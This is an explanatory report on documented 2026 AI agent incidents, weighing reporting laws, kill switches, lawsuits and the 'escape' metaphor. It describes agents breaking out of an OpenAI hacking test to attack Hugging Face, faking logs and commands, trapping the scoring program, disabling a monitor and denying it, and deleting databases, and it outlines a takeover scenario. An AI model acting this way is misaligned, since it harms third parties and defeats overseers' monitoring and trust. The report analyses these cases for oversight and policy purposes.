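| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | 44 incidents | 25 involved both overreach and deception | Almost half come from one company's reports |
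| OpenAI's disclosures | 19 cases by 16 October | Most happened in May or June | The company investigates itself |

Press coverage distorts such collections because reporters are more likely to cover a deleted company database than a deleted folder. The stories also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, usually to fix a number, a date or the name of a model. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation found that people had deleted it.

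Voluntary disclosure makes open companies look worse than secretive ones. Anthropic supplied 21 of METR's 44 incidents because it published them, so its share is little evidence of whether its agents misbehave more than those of a company that publishes nothing. OpenAI's list is also incomplete. By 26 September, the company had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One incident can affect many organisations, so that figure may exaggerate how many incidents the list omits. But Axios, as quoted in Parekh's *AI* (2026), reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

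Security researchers also publish far more than most victims do. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without the ten largest sources, the share of records with real harm rises from 24% to 40%. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they acknowledge this conflict of interest.

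Double counting is easier to correct within one collection than across several. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, almost one in five. The MIT AI Incident Tracker reclassifies records from the AI Incident Database, so adding the two together would count many events twice. Counts can also be too low, because a campaign with thousands of victims can appear as a single record.

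These distortions make trends hard to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' collection, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more reckless, but more people were also using them, and companies looked harder for incidents and published more of them after the Hugging Face break-in.

The closest thing to a failure rate comes from the replications, in which five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. These figures measure how often agents cause harm when a known hazard is present, but not how often they encounter such hazards in everyday use.

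Public reports often don't show what caused an individual failure either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and the organisations using agents keep records for investigators, since outsiders may otherwise be unable to tell whether an agent followed a planted instruction or misunderstood a genuine one. Automated monitoring could eventually supply better numbers, but someone would have to check its results. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that the company's system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and that a flag does not prove an agent disobeyed anyone.

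## Would existing rules have caught these failures?

Existing rules mostly would not have caught these failures. No reporting law in force in the summer of 2026 clearly required OpenAI or Anthropic to tell an American regulator about the break-ins, although one clause of California's SB 53 may have applied to OpenAI. Older laws on computer intrusion and unfair business practices apply more broadly, because a court can apply them without deciding whether an AI system was out of control.

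### Four incidents under five reporting rules

The answers in the table assume that each rule was in force and covered the model involved, although only SB 53 and the EU Code applied that summer. Each cell gives the words or facts the answer depends on, then the level of confidence in that reading.

| Incident | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed | FRONTIER Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
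| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Possibly, for "deceptive techniques" against the developer. Low | Probably, for "behavior other than at the request of a user". Medium | Possibly, on the same words as SB 53. Low | Yes, for "loss of control", on all but the narrowest reading. High | Probably, as a "serious" cybersecurity breach. Medium |
| Anthropic and Irregular | No: no injury, and no reported deception of Anthropic. High | Possibly, for "critical failure" of controls. Low | No, as under SB 53. High | Possibly, for "loss of control". Low | Possibly, if the breaches were "serious". Low |
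| Medicare portal | No: no injury, and no reported deception of OpenAI. Medium | Possibly, for "behavior other than at the request of a user". Medium | No, as under SB 53. Medium | Possibly, for "loss of control". Low | Possibly, if the breach was "serious". Low |
| Accidental deletion of a customer's database | No: no injury or catastrophic risk. High | No: no "increased risk of critical harm". High | No, as under SB 53. High | Probably not, unless "loss of control" covers any disobedience. Medium | Probably not, unless the loss was serious harm to property. Medium |

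The New York legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have caught more than the other state texts, because it covered unrequested behaviour and failed controls. But an incident also had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of critical harm, which the text that AGORA reprints defines as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company that nobody had asked them to attack is good evidence of such a risk. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence, since its models used basic techniques and often believed they were in a simulation.

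The Medicare breach best matches the words about a user's request. Researchers asked the agent for public spending figures, and it ran commands on a government server. But it only read some program files and created a small test file there, which is far less serious than critical harm.

Whether the FRONTIER Act would cover the Anthropic and Medicare cases depends on what "loss of control" means. Anthropic could have stopped its models at any time but did not know it needed to. A regulator could treat that as a loss of control, though a company's lawyer could argue that it was inattention instead.

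Under the EU Code, a cyberattack can count as a serious cybersecurity breach, as can a theft of model weights. It is less clear how far the Code applies to internal models that a company never sells. This matters less for the Hugging Face break-in because some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Another reason the American rules don't cover the deleted database is that they require reports only from companies that train frontier models. A firm that builds a coding agent on someone else's model would not have to report anything the agent deleted.

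These reports also go to regulators, not victims. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. If the breach counted as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report to the US Commerce Department by about 15 August. The bill's reporting section would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner.

### Did the law allow OpenAI to stay silent?

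Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Booth reported in TIME (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026) that no law had required it. According to the article, SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said the bar was so high that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that the legislature's version would have required disclosure, while the final one "allows companies to hide events like this".

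Bores is probably right about the legislature's version, which would have been in force by July if Governor Hochul had not had it rewritten. It might not have applied, though, because it covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The final version takes effect in January 2027, so it could not have required OpenAI to disclose anything that summer.

TIME's account of the California test is inaccurate. Under SB 53, a loss of control that injures one person is enough, and the figures of 50 people and $1 billion belong to the definition of catastrophic risk. This correction doesn't change the result for Hugging Face, where nobody reported an injury. But SB 53 also has a clause on models that deceive their developer, which requires no injury. It has four conditions:

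1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer. This is probably true. METR's president told the Senate that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs.
2. It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This is arguable. Many agents were worried about the program that scored the test, and OpenAI could say that a scorer is not a safety control.
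3. The deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is probably true, because the test was designed to measure hacking.
4. The deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the hardest condition to meet.

On the fourth condition, a regulator could point out that SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one route to catastrophe. OpenAI could answer that the damage was small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents took four private code repositories and that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets. Either side would have a reasonable case, so the most we can say under the statute is that the condition was possibly met.

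Arnold and Bores's view was reasonable when they gave it in July, but it is too confident now, because much of the evidence of deception came out in late August. The clause may matter more in later cases. The OpenAI agent that removed a program's monitor in October and then denied it meets the first two conditions more plainly than the Hugging Face agents do, though it is hard to see a catastrophic risk there.

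Even a mandatory report might not have reached the public. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts incident reports from the state's freedom-of-information law. From 2028, the governor and legislative leaders will get an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information, but the section does not require anyone to publish it. The legislature's version would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, also without requiring publication. OpenAI disclosed more to the public in its voluntary post than either version would have required.

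### Could there be too many reports?

The FRONTIER Act could require too many reports. If "loss of control" includes every case in which a model gets past a sandbox, a company would have to report each one to the federal government within 72 hours, even if the model reached nothing outside the company.

An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had got out of sandboxes before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company tried to close each gap it found. In November 2026, the California Attorney General filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, by the complaint's count, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

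The bill's penalties would encourage companies to report doubtful cases as well. The U.S. House text sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. It would also require the Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security to review every report from a developer. A federal office could handle eighty short reports, but OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes that September. If even a small share of those had to be reported, officials might take a long time to reach the serious ones.

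A broad trigger could also penalise careful companies. The 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to believe an incident has occurred, so a company that watches its agents closely would have to file more reports than one that doesn't. Congress could reduce both problems by defining the term. For example, companies could report within 72 hours only when an agent has reached someone else's computers, and list the breaches they stopped internally in a periodic summary.

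The broad trigger still has a good argument in its favor. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board on 27 June. If that was enough for a reasonable belief that the company had lost control of a model, OpenAI would have owed a report by 30 June, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began. An official who asked why the test was still running might have made OpenAI look at the warning again, though a report would not have stopped the agents by itself. A rule limited to breaches that had reached other people's computers might not have required a report that early.

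### How much time would a kill switch have saved?

The shutdown powers in the AI Kill Switch Act could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in only if someone had used them before 10 July.

| First chance to stop the agents | Timing | Effect of stopping them then |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: an internal team sees an agent with forbidden internet access | About six weeks before the attack | Prevents the attack |
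| 27 June: staff find the message board | 13 days before | Prevents the attack |
| 5 July: staff find that someone has taken over Artifactory | 5 days before | Prevents the attack if the tests stay off |
| 16 July: Hugging Face announces the break-in | 3 days after Hugging Face cut the agents off | Too late for Hugging Face, but early enough to protect OpenAI's own computers on 19 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI has traced the attack to its agents | 7 days after | Too late |

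OpenAI could have stopped the tests on any of these dates, and it did interrupt them in early July. But it had no rule that required staff to stop them.

The agents had reached the internet by 26 May, 55 days before 20 July, so acting on the first warning would have saved weeks. A perfect shutdown switch in July would have saved only hours, similar to the two and a half hours that the run continued when the automatic shutdown failed in OpenAI's September incident.

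The attack left little time to respond. According to the complaint by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. The California Attorney General puts the whole attack at about two and a half days. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI learned of its loss of control from its own alert or, according to the state's complaint, from Hugging Face, but in both accounts the attack was over by then.

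A government order would have come later still. The Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so a report on the Hugging Face attack could have arrived as late as 4 August. The Department of Homeland Security would then have had to determine that the bill covered the attack. Coverage is uncertain because the attack happened during testing.

In most of the other cases, too, nobody intervened in time. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach about eight weeks after it happened, and Anthropic found its earliest incidents after about three months. An agent can delete a database before anyone has time to react. The main exception is the British test, where the AI Security Institute's staff noticed a problem and shut everything down while the agents were still running.

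Supporters of a kill switch can fairly reply that it is meant for worse incidents than these. A reliable switch would be essential if a model kept operating for weeks after its developer noticed the problem, or if it resisted being turned off.

### What the companies' own frameworks would have flagged

OpenAI's framework would have led the company to examine the models' hacking ability, which was the test's purpose. The framework was less specific about the test environment, so following it would probably not have led staff to notice that the agents shared a login to a service with a route to the internet.

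Anthropic's framework would probably not have flagged anything in the company's own incidents. It has no separate threshold for hacking, and a model doing a capture-the-flag exercise does not fit its threshold for sabotage. METR's example framework would have done better with the Medicare case, because it requires new tests before a model gets new tools, such as access to the live internet. It would not have helped Anthropic much, since nobody at the company knew the models had that access. None of these frameworks is meant for incidents as small as the deletion of one customer's database.

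However, the frameworks do have some legal force. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a fine. California's law has a similar rule. A regulator could use either rule without proving an injury, a deception or a loss of control. But the company writes the framework, and some promises are harder to enforce than others. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to make a strong argument about risk than a promise to check every test network before use.

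### Laws that need no escape

Computer-crime law is mostly about permission. The California statute in LASST's suit of 29 September applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone to access it, whether or not an agent got out of a sandbox first. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST bases this allegation partly on the company's decisions to switch off safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended.

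Under a California law in force since January 2026, OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. The law, which Bot Mutiny quotes, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, preserves a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible, and a lawyer might try to count the model itself as a factor.

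LASST still has to prove knowledge. OpenAI's staff knew by 27 June that agents were misusing a shared service, but there is no public evidence that anyone there knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. LASST must also show an injury of its own, because it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public. Hugging Face could show an injury far more easily, but it was not taking action, according to LASST's founder.

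The suit asks for court orders, not damages. One would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. Such an order might not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. It could still give the company a reason to find out, because a judge would view ignored warnings more harshly once an order was in place.

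The California Attorney General also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, along with public nuisance law. In its complaint, the state rejects "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI allegedly knew its models were dangerous and tested them in an exploitable environment without proper oversight. The complaint uses the words "escaped" and "loss of control", but the case depends mostly on what OpenAI knew, did and told the public. The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A law that required incidents to be reported even when no one was injured would have given the state at least a short account of many of these incidents without a subpoena.

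The size of the penalties would depend on how a court counted violations. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, Xinhua reports. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted every customer whom the company had misled about its safeguards, the total could be very large.

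Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and others sued five AI companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with agents that "escaped". Its other examples include an agent that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and one that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The Unfair Competition Law can cover all of these, although only the first involved a sandbox.

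A victim could also sue for negligence, but would have to show that a company owed it reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused foreseeable damage. Hugging Face could point to the warnings that OpenAI missed, and Anthropic's victims could point to an internet connection that nobody had checked. Under strict product liability, a victim must prove a defect but not carelessness. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes both kinds of claim, alleging defective design and a failure to warn. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that enough such suits exist for a California court to coordinate them.

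Negligence and product liability claims work best when someone has been physically injured. American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses under these claims, and leave such losses to the parties' contract. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the outcome may therefore depend on whether the court treats data as property and on what the terms of service say. Many software contracts limit the supplier's liability to roughly what the customer paid.

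Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to notify people, even if someone else's agent caused the breach. Hugging Face would have to find out whether the five customer datasets contained personal information. At least two of Anthropic's victims could not have notified anyone before Anthropic contacted them, because they had not noticed the break-ins.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes further and counts the accidental loss or destruction of personal data as a breach. A European company whose coding agent wiped its customer records would normally have 72 hours to tell the data-protection authority, unless the loss was unlikely to put people's rights at risk. This duty fits an accidental deletion better than any other notification duty considered here, but it would fall on the company that lost the records, not on the model's developer.

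## Does the choice of metaphor change what people decide?

The choice of metaphor probably changes what people decide, but not by much. In experiments, changing one metaphorical word usually moves opinion by a few percentage points or not at all, while changing how the whole story is told moves it somewhat more. Almost all of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers answering questions about subjects such as crime and elections. There is much less evidence about the people who write laws.

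### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 American students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city, and the other half read that it was a "virus infecting" the city. The statistics were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

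The researchers had asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city, to find out which answers would fit each metaphor. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then cage or kill it, which is also how the escape story ends. Everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The researchers therefore expected the beast version to produce more calls for police and prisons, and the virus version more calls for social reform.

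Enforcement made up 74% of the answers in the beast group and 56% in the virus group. The metaphor made a difference of 18 percentage points, although most answers in both groups favoured enforcement. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most chose the statistics.

In later experiments, a single word was enough to change people's answers, but only when it described crime. When the report called crime "a beast" or "a virus" once, in its first sentence, the figures were 71% and 54%. When participants instead thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, it made no difference to their answers.

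The metaphor also affected what people wanted to investigate. When offered four issues, 40% of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. This effect disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first, which suggests that it works by changing how people interpret what they read afterwards. If so, the word "escape" would affect readers more in a headline than in a story's final paragraph.

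### Attempts to repeat the result

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), by the same researchers, found a similar effect when people chose from a list of policies. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) followed up with four experiments on 1,790 people in the Netherlands and the United States and found no effect of the metaphor.

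The researchers added a version that called crime simply "a problem", because a difference between the "beast" and "virus" groups alone cannot show which word changed people's minds. Participants ranked five policies, and each person's top two were scored together from 0 (both reforms) to 2 (both enforcement). In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average score was 1.10 for "problem", 1.05 for "beast" and 1.09 for "virus".

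Reading about crime at all seemed to matter more than which metaphor the report used. In two of the experiments, people ranked the policies before and after reading the report. Support for enforcement rose under every wording, from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. News of an AI break-in might likewise increase support for strict measures whether or not anyone calls it an escape.

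Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the disagreement came from one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people in the earlier research had rated these programmes 59 on average, but a new group in 2014 rated them 37. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted the programmes as reform, the relevant data from Steen's largest experiment and a new experiment of their own both showed a difference of about five points in the expected direction.

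One weakness of this defence is that the combined data showed the opposite result under the old scoring, with the virus group favouring enforcement more. Researchers who decide how to sort answers after seeing the data can find patterns that are not there. The earlier rating also came from only 35 people.

Another new experiment provides better evidence because it left out the disputed policy. It asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. In the beast group, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% in the virus group. If the metaphor had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 25. The effect was much smaller than in 2011. Whether someone was a Republican or a Democrat had mattered less than the metaphor in 2011, but it mattered more in the 2015 data.

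Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, reported a successful replication with 115 students and graduates, but their main analysis left out the 30 people whose answers mixed reform and enforcement equally. When they counted those answers as the 2011 study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

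### Single words and whole stories

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 91 studies with 34,783 participants. The overall effect of metaphors was a Cohen's d of 0.11, below the 0.2 that is conventionally considered small. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

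For metaphorical words, the effect size (d) was only 0.04. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read the metaphor would be more persuaded than one who read a plain version about 51% of the time, instead of the 50% expected with no effect.

The figure was 0.22, or about 56% in the same comparison, for what the researchers call metaphorical concepts. These are stories organised around a comparison, whether or not they use figurative words. An article that treats an election as a game, for example, concentrates on who is ahead in the polls. It also gives readers different facts from an article about the candidates' policies, so the metaphor may not cause the whole effect. Likewise, a reporter covering AI can use the word "escaped" once, or build a story around a captive and its keepers and never mention who set up the network.

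Metaphors had a larger effect on beliefs (0.29), such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is, than on attitudes (0.10), such as which policy to support. They had no clear effect on what people intended to do. An escape metaphor might therefore change what readers think went wrong more than how they vote.

Brugman and colleagues excluded studies that had no version without the metaphor for comparison, so they left out the 2011 crime experiments but kept the four by Steen and colleagues. Their average may still be too high, because effects were larger in journal studies than in dissertations and conference papers (0.13 against 0.05). That difference could be due to chance.

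### Would "escape" work the same way?

All the studies in the meta-analysis date from 2017 or earlier, so none tested how people respond to descriptions of today's AI agents. The effect could be larger for AI than for crime. Steen and colleagues suggest that metaphors may matter only when readers need them to understand a subject, and most people understand crime better than they understand sandboxes.

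But people may also imagine an escape when the wording doesn't suggest one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move and saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Readers of a plainer description of an AI incident might still imagine much of the same story.

A newsletter from Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, suggests three ways to tell the story of the 2026 incidents:

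- The agents are naughty children who find clever ways to sneak out. People respond with a gentle telling-off and better "parenting".
- The agents are highly intelligent guard dogs that get past the fences and menace local businesses. People ask whether they can trust the breeder, and whether the public needs strict regulation.
- The agent is a new chemical that leaks from a company's plant. People talk about negligence and who should pay for the damage.

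The newsletter's author prefers a metaphor close to the leak, calling the unintentional release of something harmful a failure of "engineering and foresight". The predicted responses are hypotheses that no data support, and some are doubtful. Dog owners often have to pay for the harm their dogs do, so the second story could also lead to demands for compensation. Senator Hawley, for example, combined talk of "rogue AI" with demands that companies pay.

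An experiment could test these predictions by randomly assigning readers to different descriptions of the same incident. Every description would have to state whether the model broke through a barrier or used an open connection. Otherwise "escaped" would give some readers an extra fact that might reasonably change their minds. The descriptions would also have to sound equally alarming. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that "problem" made crime seem much less severe than "beast" or "virus" did, so it was not a neutral comparison. "Incident" might also sound too mild.

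The researchers should ask whom readers blame, how far they trust the developer, and which remedies they want, such as thicker barriers, narrower permissions, checks on settings or a ban. They should decide in advance which remedies fit which metaphor, to avoid another dispute like the one over neighbourhood watch. They would need roughly 1,400 to 1,600 people for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasts once they have read other accounts.

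### Metaphors at five stages of policy

Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI covers more than public opinion, with examples of metaphors that may have mattered at each of five stages, from invention to the courts.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Invention | The phrase "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers interested in electric cars during an industry downturn. |
| Research on a technology's effects | Comparing software code to legal text encouraged legal scholars to study what code does in society. |
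| Setting the agenda | Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines benefited from stressing the gruesome injuries. The approach worked less well against "killer robots". |
| Making policy | Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms influenced early debates on nanotechnology. |
| Legislation and court decisions | People suing the makers of AI image generators call them "collage tools", which suggests copying. Others compare them to an art inspector who only takes measurements. |

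Most of these are case histories, so they can't show what would have happened without the metaphor, such as how electric cars would have developed without the phrase. On policymaking, Maas also cites the 2011 crime study, noting that most people chose enforcement even when the text they read described crime as a virus.

The legal examples are the most convincing, because courts use analogies openly to decide which rules apply, whereas few people in the beast experiment thought the metaphor had influenced them. In the mid-2000s, American judges in censorship cases tended to treat search engines like newspaper editorials. International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals, and each comparison has different legal consequences. Lawyers can attack a bad analogy in court, but a judge may choose an analogy to justify a decision made for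 other reasons.

### Readers, drafters and laws

The experiments support only the claim that a metaphor affects the people who read it. Whether it affects the people who draft laws, or what the final law says, are separate questions. A drafter usually knows more than a survey participant, hears from lawyers and lobbyists, and may work on a text for months. These differences might weaken a metaphor's effect, but Steen and colleagues point out that earlier studies have produced conflicting results on whether political knowledge makes people more or less open to framing.

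Researchers who analyse political texts also typically study more negative and extreme metaphors than researchers who test metaphors on readers, according to *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies. A striking phrase in a speech may therefore be quite unlike any that researchers have tested on readers.

Evidence on whether metaphors influence drafters usually comes from the drafters' own wording. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) examined how eleven laws, official guides and other frameworks describe AI agents. They argue that a G7 warning about "self-replicating" models treats a model's weights as if they were a biological virus. They also criticise Britain's data-protection regulator for describing agents as able to reason, because they think this draws attention away from the access developers grant.

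But wording is weak evidence of what a drafter had in mind. "Self-replicating" can simply mean that a model copies itself to other servers, as in METR's definition of autonomous replication. The British regulator used human-like language, but it still noticed a problem with permissions and warned about agents with access to more personal data than they need.

Early drafts, internal memos and interviews would be better evidence. Such records exist for *WarGames*, but they show more clearly that the film prompted Reagan's question than that it shaped his directive. Researchers could also describe the same incident to legislative staff in different words and ask them to draft a reporting rule.

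The wording of a final law can have more mundane origins. Drafters can copy a metaphor from an older bill, as New York's legislature did with "escape of the model weights", or use it in the press release but not in the bill, as the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act did.

A metaphor could influence a law that never mentions it. The Kill Switch Act's shutdown power resembles the recapture at the end of an escape story, but a legislator could want a way to switch off a dangerous system without thinking of it as a captive.

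## What does the escape picture hide, and what does it get right?

The escape picture is most misleading about ordinary failures, in which agents damage systems they already have access to. It is most useful for the rarer cases in which an agent recognises a limit and works around it. The picture has five parts: a captive with a will, a wall, a keeper, a safe outside world, and recapture. The recorded cases support some of these much better than others.

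### The captive

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the escape story wrongly focuses on the AI. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she said that OpenAI had trained agents to hack, set them an impossible task, given them the tools to break out, failed to monitor them, and then acted surprised. She called talk of rogue models a "very convenient framing" for the company because it excuses OpenAI and makes its product look extremely powerful. She said an independent researcher who built a worm that got out of a poor sandbox and spread across the internet "would definitely be in a lot of trouble".

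Lawfare made a similar criticism of OpenAI's July disclosure, which described very capable models rather than a negligent company. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," Lawfare wrote. The criticism fits that disclosure better than the much fuller account OpenAI published in August, in which the company admitted that monitors were missing and warnings were mishandled.

Khlaaf doesn't believe the models have intentions of their own, but she pointed out that anyone who does should have secured the test far more carefully. If the models did have such intentions, the conduct of the people running the test would look worse.

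Even when a company is fully responsible, its agents can have done something it did not ask for. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, that there was "no human in the loop" and that the attack "was not intended". OpenAI had asked each agent to exploit a particular weakness in a particular program, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of that task. One critic told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", but Hobbhahn objected in the same article that agents repeatedly chose their own routes.

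The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their intended scope. One noted this, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board considered alerting OpenAI.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators, defends using words such as "motives" and "goals". In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, she explained that developers first train a model to imitate human text, which gives it concepts such as sacrifice. They then reward it for completing hard tasks in order to produce software that pursues goals creatively. She also called the agents' drives alien in many ways.

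The traps that the agents set for the program that scored their test are good evidence for her view. They worked like this:

1. An agent rigged the file in which it had to leave its answer.
2. It submitted the answer, and the scoring program opened the file.
3. The trap sent information about the scoring program to the message board.
4. The agent's own run ended, so only other agents could use the information.

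The agents improved their traps as they went. The first ones showed only that something had read the file, while later ones sent back part of the command the scorer had run. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the behaviors used in the July attack, such as probing infrastructure, but Cotra argued that it could not have rewarded the whole plan.

Khlaaf suspects that the agents' language imitates hackers' message boards from the early 2000s, and wants investigators to examine the training data and rewards. That would be worth doing, since the language alone proves little. But the traps worked regardless of where the agents learned that language, and a defender has to deal with the plan either way.

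But unlike the captive, the agents showed little sign of wanting freedom for its own sake. Cotra said they barely thought about humans. They did work to improve their internet access because it might be generally useful to the group, so they showed something like a captive's wish for more freedom, but as a means to a better score.

Part of this dispute is about tone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as forming "civilizations", and critics objected that this took attention away from OpenAI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, accepted their point about accountability but thought such metaphors help non-experts understand why the attack matters. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, preferred the dry style of a crash report. Such a report can also describe purposeful behaviour, such as a pilot's decisions.

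### "More than 50% of the way"

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her impression of how far along the incident was between the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier and a full takeover, not the probability of a takeover. She was giving her personal view, not METR's.

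A typical case back then was one agent editing the tests its program had to pass, which might take minutes. In one of the most ambitious cases METR had described, an agent accidentally crashed the service that supplied its tasks, then spent a few hours trying to hack into METR to restore the service. In July, more than 1,000 agents cooperated for days and tried to fake the records of what they had done.

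When readers asked what she meant, she explained on 30 August that after another jump of this size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thought they would probably be able to do so within six months. They could then draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the hidden agents could come to control the company, and by then governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

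Khlaaf told PBS that she completely disagreed. In her view, the investigators should have said they lacked the evidence for a clear conclusion, because they had seen the agents' messages and written reasoning but no system logs. She said they had speculated and helped to absolve OpenAI.

She is right that the evidence is limited, if not about every detail. The transcripts recorded the agents' commands as well as their reasoning, but agents had faked commands in about 7% of them. Kahn reports that OpenAI had not preserved about a tenth of the activity logs and did not give the investigators access to the main model. These gaps weaken Cotra's forecast more than her account of July. Hugging Face's and OpenAI's own records confirm the break-in, and the faked commands are evidence of the deception that worried her. No comparable evidence shows that the second half of the distance would be as easy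 as the first. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI cluster, but they were so conspicuous that the company soon stopped them.

It is also hard to separate the effect of capability from the other things that changed. The agents in July had a message board, impossible tasks and very large computing budgets. Among Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped, although that was a single run. Hobbhahn and Cotra have good reason to expect that more capable agents will do more damage when they overstep, but weaker evidence that these agents will overstep more often.

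In Cotra's scenario, the agents would stay inside the company, where the computing power and the next models are. This is not really an escape, so preventing them from leaving the company would not stop them.

### The wall

Most agents that people use at work already have access to the systems they can damage. Lieu describes one that deleted a software company's entire production database in April 2026. When asked why, it replied that it had been trying to fix a mismatch in login details and should have asked first. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but nothing in the account involves the agent getting past a barrier.

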